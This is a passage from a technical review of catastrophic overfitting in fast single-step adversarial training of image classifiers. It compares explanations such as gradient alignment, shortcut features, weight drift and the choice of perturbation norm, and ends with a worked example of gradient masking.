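The loop sometimes reverses without PGD. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) reports a 200-epoch run with random-start FGSM at 8/255 in which robustness collapsed at epoch 22, returned at epoch 45 and disappeared for good after epoch 72. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that random starts help mainly with such recoveries, because a gradient from a different point may still lead to a harmful perturbation. It tested this by training without random starts and switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, while ordinary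 random-start training failed after about 15,000 batches. According to *ZeroGrad* (2021), the same research found brief collapses even in successful FGSM runs when it measured robustness batch by batch.

This is good causal evidence that a stronger attack can break the loop, but it does not explain why the curvature begins to rise.

### One filter can be enough

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect. Its one convolutional layer had four filters, each computing a weighted sum over a 3 by 3 patch of pixels, and a second layer combined the results. The network collapsed around epoch 6 when trained with FGSM at 10/255.

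One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. After the collapse, this filter and its outgoing weights grew much larger than the others. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

The reason lies in the network's activation function, which passes on positive filter outputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Only patches with a positive output contribute to the input gradient. On a clean image, the Laplace filter's output was mostly negative. Small random noise made nearly half of the outputs positive, so a largely different set of patches determined the gradient. For a network with a single filter and equal outgoing weights, gradient alignment is

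(patches active in both images) / √(patches active in the clean image × patches active in the noisy image)

Suppose 4 of 100 patches are active in the clean image, 49 are active in the noisy one, and 2 are active in both. The alignment is then 2/√(4 × 49) ≈ 0.14, even though the noise may be invisible.

FGSM training works at first because gradient alignment starts high and becomes low only through training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a one-layer network with random initial weights, many filters and many patches has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5 at any radius, and close to 1 at small radii. Their 18-layer network started with an alignment of 0.85.

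Setting the filter to zero is a causal test only of what makes this small network nonlinear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that gradient alignment recovered, but do not say whether robust accuracy did too. They also looked in deep networks for individual filters responsible for the collapse, but found none.

### Weak points between the image and the full step

Kim and colleagues located some of the adversarial examples that FGSM misses. They took images that the network classified correctly both before and after the full FGSM step, and tested 100 points on the line between the original and perturbed versions. In a collapsed network, many images had a stretch in the middle of this line where the network's prediction was wrong, as in the calculation above. They call this decision boundary distortion and measure it as the share of images with such a stretch.

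The timing of the distortion closely matches that of the collapse. In the run with two collapses, distortion appeared at epoch 22, vanished during the recovery and returned with the final collapse. Measured batch by batch, PGD perturbations became smaller as robustness fell, which suggests that the nearest adversarial examples had moved closer to the original inputs. The input gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier size. Networks trained with two-step PGD at the same radius showed no distortion.

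*SORA* shows how irregular the loss can become along this line. After FGSM training at 8/255 had collapsed, the network resisted steps of 6/255 but often failed at 2/255. When the step was reversed, which should lower the loss, the network did well at 2/255 and badly at 6/255. In another run, gradient alignment, which indicates local linearity, began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

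To test whether distortion matters, Kim and colleagues changed the training attack. They computed the usual FGSM direction, checked a few points along it and trained on the nearest one that the network misclassified, or on the full step if it classified them all correctly. Distortion stayed at zero and training did not collapse. Many of these perturbations were shorter than a full step, which alone might have prevented the collapse, so they also ran a control using random-start FGSM. The control gave every image the average perturbation size that their method had used in the same epoch, and its training still collapsed.

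This is one of the better causal tests in the literature because it separates the position of the weak points from the average length of the perturbation. It shows that correcting the weak points along the FGSM direction is enough to prevent the collapse in this setting. However, the account only describes the damage and does not explain why a network would develop such a strange loss.

### Causing a collapse on demand

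Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the data. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own simple pattern v and added it to every image of that class:

new image = x + β·v(y)

Each entry of v is either +1 or −1, so β is the amount by which the pattern changes every colour value. The patterns reveal the label perfectly and are easy to learn. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then trained networks with plain FGSM at radii of 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images does not collapse. The outcome depended on the strength of the pattern compared with the radius:

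- If β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the patterns and became about as robust as usual.
- If β was much larger than ε, the patterns alone were enough to classify the images robustly.
- If β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

The last case is difficult because an attacker can erase most or all of the pattern. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, for example, the attacker can reduce the pattern's strength to 2/255, and the image's own content may then obscure it. A robust network has to combine the pattern with ordinary image features, which are harder to learn.

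Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked which features the networks used by testing them on images with the patterns of their own class, no patterns, or the patterns of other classes. The ordinarily trained network relied only on the patterns, while the PGD-trained network used both patterns and image content. The FGSM-trained network also used both until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began to rely only on the patterns.

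They measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, averaged over 100 training images. It rose steeply before epoch 8 under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but kept rising under FGSM, to a value 100 times as high. In their explanation, a network needs more curvature to combine the two kinds of features, and the added curvature makes FGSM's attacks ineffective as a side effect. Once FGSM no longer forces the network to be robust, the network can return to the easy features.

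A control experiment supports the first part of this explanation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed everything in the images that overlapped with the patterns, so that a linear classifier could detect the patterns without interference. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse at any of the pattern strengths and radii tried before.

These experiments show that features in the data can cause a collapse. The effect also appeared on four other image datasets, in a larger network, with random patterns and with Euclidean perturbations. It is less certain that natural features cause the collapse on unmodified images. Curvature follows the same two-phase course on the original CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but that is a correlation. Removing fine detail from the images with a low-pass filter gives a stronger hint. At 8/255, this raised the robust accuracy of an FGSM-trained network from 0.0% to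 47.0%, close to the 49.7% of a PGD-trained network on the same images. This is consistent with the noise-amplifying filter in the four-filter network. At 16/255, however, the FGSM-trained network still ended at 0.0%, so fine detail cannot be the whole cause.

### Does the perturbation reveal the label?

A collapsed network often classifies FGSM images better than clean ones. In tests by Kim and colleagues, networks trained with random-start FGSM averaged 84.5% accuracy on clean images and 95.1% under FGSM. When the attack perturbed only the images that a network had classified correctly, overall accuracy was 84.4%. The perturbations therefore changed almost none of the correct predictions and corrected about two thirds of the wrong ones, whereas an attack that had merely become harmless would have left accuracy about the same.

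Catastrophic overfitting resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw in 2016, in which the perturbation carries information about the correct label. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), He, Li and colleagues proposed that robustness collapses because the network learns to recognise this information. They found that the convolution channels that recognise it become dominant, while those that recognise image content weaken.

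*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to training images so that the network learns to link the trigger to a label. In FGSM training, the trigger would come from the network's own gradients. If so, the perturbations for images of one class should share a component.

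Zhao and colleagues tested this by keeping a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and adding a training term that pushes new perturbations away from that average. With random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, accuracy under 50-step PGD at the end of training was 0.00% without the term and 21.00% with it. The term also reduced clean accuracy from 80.80% to 73.34%. They also trained collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch, which removed the symptoms for a while, but the collapse tended to return when single-step training resumed.

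Both experiments test causation by changing something and observing the effect, but neither shows that triggers in particular are the cause. The extra term might stabilise training in some other way, and clean images would help only temporarily under any explanation that attributes catastrophic overfitting to the one-step attack.

Direct evidence of a shared trigger is weak. Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations for different classes were easy to separate before the collapse and overlapped completely afterwards, whereas a strong trigger should have the opposite effect. They argue that the trigger makes up only a small part of the perturbation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found that FGSM perturbations stopped resembling the class patterns after the collapse and looked like noise. Collapsed networks probably use information about the label, since their FGSM accuracy is high, but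 it is unclear whether this starts the collapse or follows from it.

### Following the weights through the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied how the weights move during a collapse. Most earlier measurements came once per epoch, which is too infrequent to track this movement. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% from one epoch to the next, with no reliable warning in the epoch-level records.

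Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an 18-layer residual network and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches. One set was the current weights, w. The other was a running average, w̄, which changes slowly:

new w̄ = 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w

Training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds. The table compares the last healthy checkpoint with the next one.

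| Measurement | Current weights, before | Current weights, 100 batches later | Averaged weights, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the steep fall took only 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, so someone watching only that measure would have thought training was going well.

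The averaged weights stayed robust partly because they lag behind the current weights. After 100 batches, the weights from those batches make up only about 5% of the average. Lag is a less convincing explanation over longer periods. Pan examined 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark by Pan and Yao. The averaged weights also collapsed in four of them, 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights, but never collapsed in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could examine, 1 to 29 epochs after the current weights.

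#### A nearly flat path

The central experiment follows the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

w(α) = w̄ + α·(w − w̄)

At α = 0 the network has the averaged weights, and at α = 1 the current ones. Pan interpolated between 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after, and recomputed the FGSM attack at every point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along all 12 paths. On the six post-collapse paths, the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under ten-step PGD, mostly beyond α = 0.6. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the averaged ones.

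Pan concludes that the change that destroys robustness barely affects the training loss. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, so if they drift away from the robust region along this nearly flat direction, it does almost nothing to return them.

The 7.5% figure probably makes the path look flatter than it is. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over the classes. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, the lowest possible loss is about 1.44, while a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 2.0, a change of 7.5% is 0.15, about a sixth of the gap between these two values. The change in robustness is still far larger, so the main finding holds.

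#### Drift or reward?

Pan's account conflicts with the shortcut explanation of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, because a shortcut would lower the training loss and drift would not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the loss under FGSM fell when their four-filter network collapsed. In their deep network, FGSM accuracy doubled, which suggests that the loss fell there too. Pan found no improvement, but measured it only within several hundred batches of the collapse and relative to the averaged weights, so the loss might still improve later.

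Random drift also does not easily explain the timing of the collapse. Runs with three different seeds all collapsed within the same three epochs, which suggests a consistent bias more than random drift. Pan acknowledges that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that eventually moves the averaged weights along with the current ones, but Pan's argument that averaging cancels the drift assumes that no such bias exists. This assumption is more plausible for Pan's own training method, which adds terms to keep the outputs for clean and perturbed images close together.

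The path experiment shows that moving the weights in this direction is enough to destroy robustness, but it does not show what moves them there during training. Resetting the weights to their average is a more direct causal test. It prevented collapse in Pan's own method but not in plain FGSM training, where Pan had measured the drift. The nearly flat loss is therefore a good explanation of why training does not return to the robust region, but it does not explain well why training leaves that region.

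#### Early signs

The collapse is more gradual than the fall in PGD accuracy suggests. In Pan's measurements, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the fall. Over the last 3,000 batches, the variance of this cosine also grew by a factor of 150 to 280 in the two runs Pan analysed, and successive values became more correlated. Systems close to a tipping point often behave this way because they recover more slowly from small disturbances. The order of events supports the feedback loop, in which the one-step attack weakens before robustness disappears.

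Some images also lose their robustness earlier than others. Pan followed 1,000 validation images, using the same random start for PGD at each checkpoint. Of the images that were robust at the outset, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The network had generally classified these images by a narrower margin, with the correct class scoring a median of 1.02 above the next highest, compared with 1.62 for the others. Images lost their robustness in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The order therefore depends partly on the images themselves, but these correlations do not identify what starts the process.

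Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. Pan found that merely adding measurements during training, which changes the sequence of random numbers, changed which runs collapsed.

#### Early layers or late ones?

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* that the damage was mainly in the early layers. They trained an 18-layer network with random-start FGSM at 16/255 and measured how much the loss changed when they added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. The early layers were the least sensitive before the collapse, the first to become sensitive during it, and the most sensitive afterwards. Their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify a signal, nearly tripled.

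Lin and colleagues then removed the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network. FGSM accuracy fell by 22 points, while PGD accuracy rose to 2.65%. Removing small weights made almost no difference, and removing large weights from the last layers had less effect. The large weights in the early layers help the network resist FGSM, but removing them restored very little real robustness.

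Pan found that the weights changed most in later layers. Eight groups of weights, all in the last two of the network's four stages, accounted for 58% of the total squared change across the collapse. PGD accuracy fell from 40.9% before the collapse to 4.3% after it. Restoring the most-changed fifth of the weight groups raised it to 13.3%, while restoring a random selection of the same size lowered it to 1.0%.

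The two findings are compatible, because a small change in an early layer can affect every layer after it, while later layers have more weights, so their total change can be large. The experiments also used different radii and different starting points for FGSM. In both, changing a limited set of weights recovered less than a third of the lost robustness, whereas removing a single filter from the four-filter network restored most of the gradient alignment.

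## Does the Euclidean norm prevent collapse?

All the FGSM collapses described so far happened during L-infinity training, except one that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues induced with Euclidean perturbations. Mehouachi and Jabari argue that this pattern is no coincidence. They start from the two CIFAR-10 runs mentioned earlier, in which L-infinity training at 8/255 collapsed and Euclidean training at 32/255 did not. The input gradient also rose sharply during the L-infinity collapse, but not in the Euclidean run.

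Mehouachi and Jabari limited the claim to small perturbations in the 2025 conference version, *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, but the abstract of the 2026 revision omits this condition. The condition matters because the perturbations in the Euclidean run were only about a fourteenth as long as those in the L-infinity run.

### When the gradient concentrates

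Mehouachi and Jabari's explanation starts with how evenly the gradient is spread over the input's coordinates. If a few gradient entries are much larger than the rest, the gradient points mainly along those coordinates, while its sign vector, which FGSM follows, points equally along every coordinate.

To measure this, they adapted the participation ratio, which physicists use to estimate how many places an electron effectively occupies:

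PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

This equals d if all the entries of g have the same absolute value and 1 if only one entry is nonzero, so it can be read as an effective number of coordinates.

The angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector follows directly. Their dot product is the sum of the absolute entries, ‖g‖₁. The gradient has length ‖g‖₂, and the sign vector has length √d if no entry is zero. Therefore

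cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂·√d) = √(PR₁/d)

Here are two gradients with 100 entries and the same Euclidean norm.

| | Spread out | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute entries | fifty 7s and fifty 1s | one 49 and ninety-nine 1s |
| ‖g‖₂ | 50 | 50 |
| ‖g‖₁ | 400 | 148 |
| PR₁ | 64 | 8.8 |
| cos θ | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| θ | 37° | 73° |

In the concentrated gradient, one coordinate accounts for 96% of the squared length, but for 1% of the squared length of the FGSM step.

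On a linear loss the angle would do no harm, since FGSM would still be the best step in the cube. It matters once the loss curves. The linear estimate of the rise in loss is ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂cos θ, and with curvature of at most λ the estimate is wrong by at most ½λ‖δ‖₂². Dividing the second by the first gives the largest possible relative error:

λ‖δ‖₂ / (2‖g‖₂·cos θ)

Mehouachi and Jabari do not write down this ratio, but it makes their argument more precise. The ratio increases with the perturbation's length and with the angle. For FGM the cosine is 1. For an FGSM step of the same length, the bound is 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as large as for FGM with the spread-out gradient, and 3.4 times as large with the concentrated one.

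In Mehouachi and Jabari's CIFAR-10 measurements, PR₁ dropped sharply when training collapsed, so the angle widened. This is only a correlation, and the concentration could be a result of the collapse, which changes the network's gradients in many ways. Mehouachi and Jabari also describe a moderate rise in PR₁ before the drop and a partial recovery after it, and say the pattern needs more experiments.

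Noise would also matter under this account. The paper proves that adding uniform noise to the gradient very probably raises PR₁ in high dimensions, provided the noise outweighs enough of the gradient's small entries. In the concentrated example, noise between −3 and 3 would raise PR₁ from 8.8 to about 16. But the proof does not cover random-start FGSM, which adds noise to the image, and that noise affects the gradient only through the network.

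### A separate norm for each image

As p falls from infinity (the L-infinity norm) to 2 (the Euclidean norm), the angle between the best linear step and the gradient shrinks steadily. Mehouachi and Jabari first trained networks with p fixed at different values. They always took one step from the clean image, without noise, at a radius of 8/255. With p = 2 or 4, training was stable but the networks reached only 20% to 40% accuracy under 50-step PGD. With p of 32 or more, the networks were more robust at first and then collapsed. The highest p that avoided collapse was about 16 to 32 on CIFAR-10 and higher on SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 training already failed at 16.

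Since no single value suited every dataset, they developed adaptive Lp-FGSM, which sets p separately for each image in each batch:

1. Compute the input gradient g at the clean image and its angle θ to its sign vector.
2. Set a slightly smaller target angle, (1 − β)θ. They recommend a β between 0.01 and 0.1.
3. Find the p whose step makes roughly the target angle with the gradient.
4. Take that step with radius ε and train on the result.

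Step 3 uses a first-order approximation. With 1/p + 1/q = 1,

q = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1) / ΔH

Let ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁ be each entry's share of the gradient g. The entropy gap ΔH is the plain average of −log ρᵢ over the coordinates minus the average weighted by ρᵢ. The weighted average is the Shannon entropy of the shares. The gap is zero if all entries have the same magnitude.

For the spread-out example, ΔH is 0.73, and with β = 0.01 the rule gives p ≈ 153. For the concentrated example, ΔH is 1.25 and p ≈ 32. Concentration lowers p, as intended, and here it also raises the entropy gap. In Mehouachi and Jabari's training runs, however, the gap fell together with PR₁ at the collapse, so the entropy gap is not simply a second measure of concentration.

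The method needs no extra pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, with 30 epochs and β = 0.01, it prevented collapse at every radius tested.

| L-infinity radius | Plain FGSM, AutoAttack | Adaptive, AutoAttack | Adaptive, 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 61.58% | 62.12% | 69.62% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 42.43% | 51.31% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 32.13% | 41.09% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 25.89% | 37.16% |

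The difference in accuracy between the two attacks grows from 7 points at the smallest radius to 11 at the largest, so the PGD figures overstate the method's robustness most where training is hardest. The results for one baseline, random-start FGSM at 8/255, are also puzzling. Its accuracy is 0.00% under PGD in one table and 35.77% under AutoAttack in another, with hardly any variation between seeds. The same networks could not plausibly produce both figures, so the training settings probably differed.

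On ImageNet, Mehouachi and Jabari fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 for 15 epochs with β = 0.1 and compared it with published results for other methods. Under 50-step PGD, adaptive Lp-FGSM had an accuracy of 37.94% at 2/255, 28.35% at 4/255 and 19.79% at 6/255. Plain FGSM had 38.21%, 25.86% and 0.08% at the same radii. The benefit therefore appears mainly at 6/255, where plain FGSM collapses.

They also tested the method under the benchmark protocol of Pan and Yao, with an 18-layer network, 100 epochs and β = 0.04. On CIFAR-10 it reached 46.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.28% for plain FGSM, and took 2% more time. It reached 49.62% after they added a noisy start and a penalty on differences between the outputs for the starting and perturbed images. FGSM with the same additions collapsed on one of three seeds and reached 49.34% on the other two. This comparison is a useful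 control because only the attack step differs, but three runs are a small sample.

On CIFAR-100, adaptive Lp-FGSM without the additions collapsed late in training, and the reported 24.27% comes from an earlier checkpoint. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for this dataset. In separate 200-epoch runs with a wide residual network, they saw no collapse on either dataset. Adjusting the norm can therefore prevent collapse, but only if β is large enough for the dataset.

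### Lowering p also shortens the perturbation

At a fixed radius, lowering p both turns the step towards the gradient and shortens it. The longest perturbation in an Lp ball with p ≥ 2 has a Euclidean length of ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p). Mehouachi and Jabari give this formula but no values for their runs. For d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the formula gives the lengths below. The last column is the radius at which an FGSM step would have the same length.

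| p | Longest perturbation | Equivalent FGSM radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.1/255 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 1.1/255 |
| 16 | 1.05 | 4.8/255 |
| 32 | 1.35 | 6.2/255 |
| Infinity | 1.74 | 8/255 |

The actual perturbations are a little shorter because the gradient's entries differ in size. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the perturbations are about 6% shorter at p = 4 and 1% shorter at p = 32.

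These lengths explain much of the pattern in the results with fixed p. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM works up to 6/255. An Lp step at 8/255 has that length at p ≈ 28, which is within the range of 16 to 32 where Mehouachi and Jabari located the limit. In experiments by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, the FGSM limit on CIFAR-100 was between 5/255 and 6/255, which corresponds to a p of 17 to 28. Mehouachi and Jabari saw failures at a similar p, from 16 upwards.

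Short perturbations can also explain why low values of p gave so little robustness. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports FGSM training with steps of only 1/255, about the length of the p = 4 perturbations. The network reached 20% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, which is at the lower end of the range Mehouachi and Jabari found for p = 2 and 4.

The step's direction changes little when p is high. At p = 32, a coordinate whose gradient entry is a thousandth of another's still moves 80% as far. In the concentrated example above, the adaptive rule reduces the angle between the step and the gradient from 73° to 72°, but makes the step 15% shorter than FGSM's. For the spread-out gradient, the step is 3% shorter. The method therefore shortens the perturbation most for images with the most concentrated gradients, which might stabilise training even if direction had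 no effect.

Perturbation length explains two results less well. Plain FGSM collapses at smaller radii on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, so length alone predicts that the limit for p is lower on SVHN, but Mehouachi and Jabari found that it is higher. The adaptive method's stability at 16/255 is also hard to attribute to length. Shortening the perturbations to the length of a 6/255 FGSM step would require p to be about 8 or less, and with β = 0.01 the rule gives such values only for extremely concentrated gradients. Different networks and schedules could partly explain both discrepancies.

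Mehouachi and Jabari did not run a comparison that changed the norm but kept the Euclidean length of the perturbations fixed. In their comparison of the two norms, the lengths differ by a factor of fourteen. Their series with fixed p uses the same ε for every p, so at p = 2 the perturbations are 55 times shorter than those of FGSM.

### Collapse at a Euclidean radius of 2

Euclidean training collapses if the radius is large enough. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on unmodified CIFAR-10 images with plain FGM and saw catastrophic overfitting at a radius of around 2. An FGSM step of about 9/255 has the same Euclidean length.

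They then repeated their experiment with added class patterns under the Euclidean norm. At a radius of 1.5, the original images caused no collapse, but adding patterns about as strong as the radius did. At a radius of 1, no pattern strength they tried caused collapse. Training just below the limit thus looks the same as under the L-infinity norm. It is stable on ordinary images, but a suitable feature in the data can make it collapse.

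This is the fairest available comparison of the two norms because the same group trained the same kind of network with FGSM on the same 30-epoch schedule. FGSM was stable at 6/255, a Euclidean length of 1.30, and collapsed at 8/255, a length of 1.74. FGM was stable at 1.5 and collapsed near 2. In terms of length, the Euclidean limit could be anywhere from no higher than the L-infinity limit to about one and a half times as high. Testing more closely spaced radii would narrow this range.

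The Euclidean run that Mehouachi and Jabari used as evidence of stability had a radius about one-sixteenth of that at which FGM collapsed. Reducing an FGSM radius of 8/255 by the same factor would give 0.5/255, where collapse would be unexpected.

Collapse is less of a concern at the radii used in practice. The standard CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 is a quarter of the collapse radius. Goodwin and colleagues' radius of 1.0 is half of it and matches the setting that stayed stable even with added patterns. This makes a hidden collapse in their CIFAR-10 run less likely but does not rule one out, because they used a deeper network and trained for 150 epochs instead of 30, and longer training can lower the collapse radius. In the 200-epoch FGSM runs of *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, steps of 5/255 were safe but 6/255 were not.

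### Same length, different direction

Andriushchenko and Flammarion made the strongest case that length matters, arguing that a random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested this by computing a random-start FGSM perturbation with step size α for each image and stretching it to the length of the plain FGSM perturbation. The direction stays close to the random noise when α is small and turns towards the sign vector as α grows.

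The table gives robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, measured at the end of training. The cosines come from a calculation, not from the paper. Like the earlier calculations, it makes the simplifying assumption that the noise is independent of the gradient's sign.

| Step size before stretching | Cosine with the sign vector | Radius 8/255 | Radius 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25ε | 0.39 | 34.2% | 19.2% |
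| 0.5ε | 0.66 | 36.4% | 19.0% |
| 0.75ε | 0.83 | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| ε | 0.92 | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| Plain FGSM | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the perturbations in a column have the same length, yet some runs collapsed and others did not, so direction matters. The stable runs at 12/255 used perturbations about twice as long as those with which plain FGSM collapsed at 6/255. Length also matters, because training with the direction that had a cosine of 0.83 was stable at the smaller radius but collapsed at the larger one.

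Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found further evidence that perturbation length alone does not explain collapse. They stopped clipping random-start perturbations to the cube, which makes the perturbations about 40% longer when α = ε, yet training stayed stable up to 11/255 instead of 8/255. *SORA* also argues that keeping the size and direction of perturbations fixed makes collapse worse.

None of this shows that the Euclidean direction is safer. The stable runs in the table turned the perturbation from the sign vector towards random noise, which weakens the attack. FGM turns it towards the gradient, which makes the linear attack as strong as possible for a given length, so the two changes might affect stability quite differently. If training stays stable because the perturbation has a smaller component along the gradient, the Euclidean direction could even make collapse more likely than the sign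 vector does at equal length.

### One-step training against sparse perturbations

*Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that training is more likely to collapse under the L1 norm than under the Euclidean or L-infinity norm. Because L1 perturbations are sparse, this suggests that collapse does not come mainly from the L-infinity norm's equal changes to every coordinate.

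The best linear L1 step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient entry, but practical attacks spread the budget equally over the K coordinates with the largest entries. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) attribute the collapse to this strong bias toward sparse perturbations, because the network learns to resist them but stays vulnerable to denser ones within the same budget.

The geometry for the L1 norm is the reverse of the L-infinity case. In the example above, a step along a single coordinate has a cosine of 0.98 with the concentrated gradient but only 0.14 with the spread-out one. Because the L1 step aligns closely with a concentrated gradient, Mehouachi and Jabari's mechanism would have to be restated to cover both norms. One version that might cover both is that one-step training becomes unstable when the shape of the ball forces the step far from the gradient.

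Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Fast-EG-l1, fits this version. It takes a Euclidean step and only then returns to the L1 ball:

δ = projection of (δ + √ε·g/‖g‖₂) onto the L1 ball of radius 2ε

The projection reduces all coordinates by the same amount and sets the small ones to zero. On CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 12, the method reached 50.27% accuracy under AutoAttack in 0.67 hours. Random-start FGSM adapted to the L1 norm reached 36.29% in 0.76 hours, and training with a multi-step attack reached 55.77% in 2.58 hours. On 100 ImageNet classes at a radius of 72, the method reached 46.74% and the adapted FGSM reached 36.64%.

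Besides using the Euclidean direction, Fast-EG-l1 doubled the training radius from 12 to 24 and changed the Euclidean length of the perturbations. With a radius of 12, it reached only 38.15%, so the doubled radius is responsible for much of the gain. An L1 budget of 12 spread over 31 coordinates, 1% of the image, gives a Euclidean length of 2.2. For a gradient with normally distributed entries, one Fast-EG-l1 step from zero changes about a quarter of the coordinates and has a length of only about 1.1, even at the doubled radius. At a fixed L1 norm, sparser perturbations generally have a greater Euclidean length, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of length from that of direction either.

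Training with a multi-step attack can still collapse if each step changes too few coordinates. *Mind the box* (2021) describes a collapse in training with a ten-step L1 attack that changed only about 1% of coordinates per step. Changing 5% prevented the collapse, but final robust accuracy was only around 50%. An attack that adapts the sparsity for each image avoided the collapse and reached 59.7%.

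Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, report that one-step training also collapses under the L0 norm, which counts how many values change but doesn't limit how much they change. It collapses because a single step picks poor locations for the changes. They also found that the loss is more irregular under this norm than under the other three. One-step training can therefore collapse under all four norms, including the Euclidean norm.

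### Separating length from direction

In Mehouachi and Jabari's comparison of the two norms, the difference in perturbation length probably accounts for nearly all of the Euclidean advantage. It changes the bound on the relative error of the linear estimate by a factor of 14. The difference in direction changes the bound by a factor of 1.25 if the gradient's entries are normally distributed, since the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is then √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. This rough comparison assumes the same curvature and gradient size in both networks, and the factor for direction grows if the gradient is concentrated in a few entries.

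A factor of 1.25 at equal length would mean that FGM collapses at perturbations 25% longer than those at which FGSM collapses. The thresholds of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues are consistent with this, but also with no difference. It is therefore plausible that FGM's direction gives it an advantage, though by this estimate the advantage is modest until the gradient begins to concentrate.

One could test this directly by training networks with p = 2, 4, 16, 32 and infinity, rescaling every perturbation to the same Euclidean length. Repeating this at lengths from 1.0 to 2.5, with the same schedule and several random seeds, would show the length at which training collapses for each p. If that length is about the same for every p, the Euclidean norm protects training only because its usual radii are small. If it increases as p falls, the direction of the step also helps.

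The adaptive method needs its own control. One option is to train on FGSM steps, each shortened to the length of the adaptive perturbation for the same image. Matching only the average size in each epoch, as Kim and colleagues' control did, would be too coarse here because the adaptive rule shortens some images' perturbations much more than others'. If the shortened FGSM steps also prevent collapse, the participation ratio is useful as a signal of when to take a smaller step, and changing the norm is unnecessary.

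## Gradient masking and how to test for it

Any such comparison needs a reliable measure of robustness, and PGD does not always provide one. Gradient masking can make any gradient-based attack miss adversarial examples, and it hid the weakness of L-infinity-trained MNIST networks to Euclidean attacks. Networks trained against single-step attacks are especially prone to it.

### A loss curve that defeats one step

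Take a two-class network with a single input value, let the perturbation δ run from −1 to 1, and suppose the loss is

L(δ) = 0.5 + 0.4δ − 0.06·sin(10δ)

The loss mostly rises from left to right, with a small ripple. When the loss is above 0.69, the network gives the correct label a probability below one half, so its prediction is wrong.

The slope is 0.4 − 0.6·cos(10δ), which is −0.2 at the clean input. A one-step attack therefore moves left to δ = −1, where the loss is only 0.07. This raises the probability of the correct label from 61% to 93%. But at δ = 1 the loss is 0.93 and the network misclassifies the input. Training on the one-step attack would never correct this weakness, because the attack always moves left.

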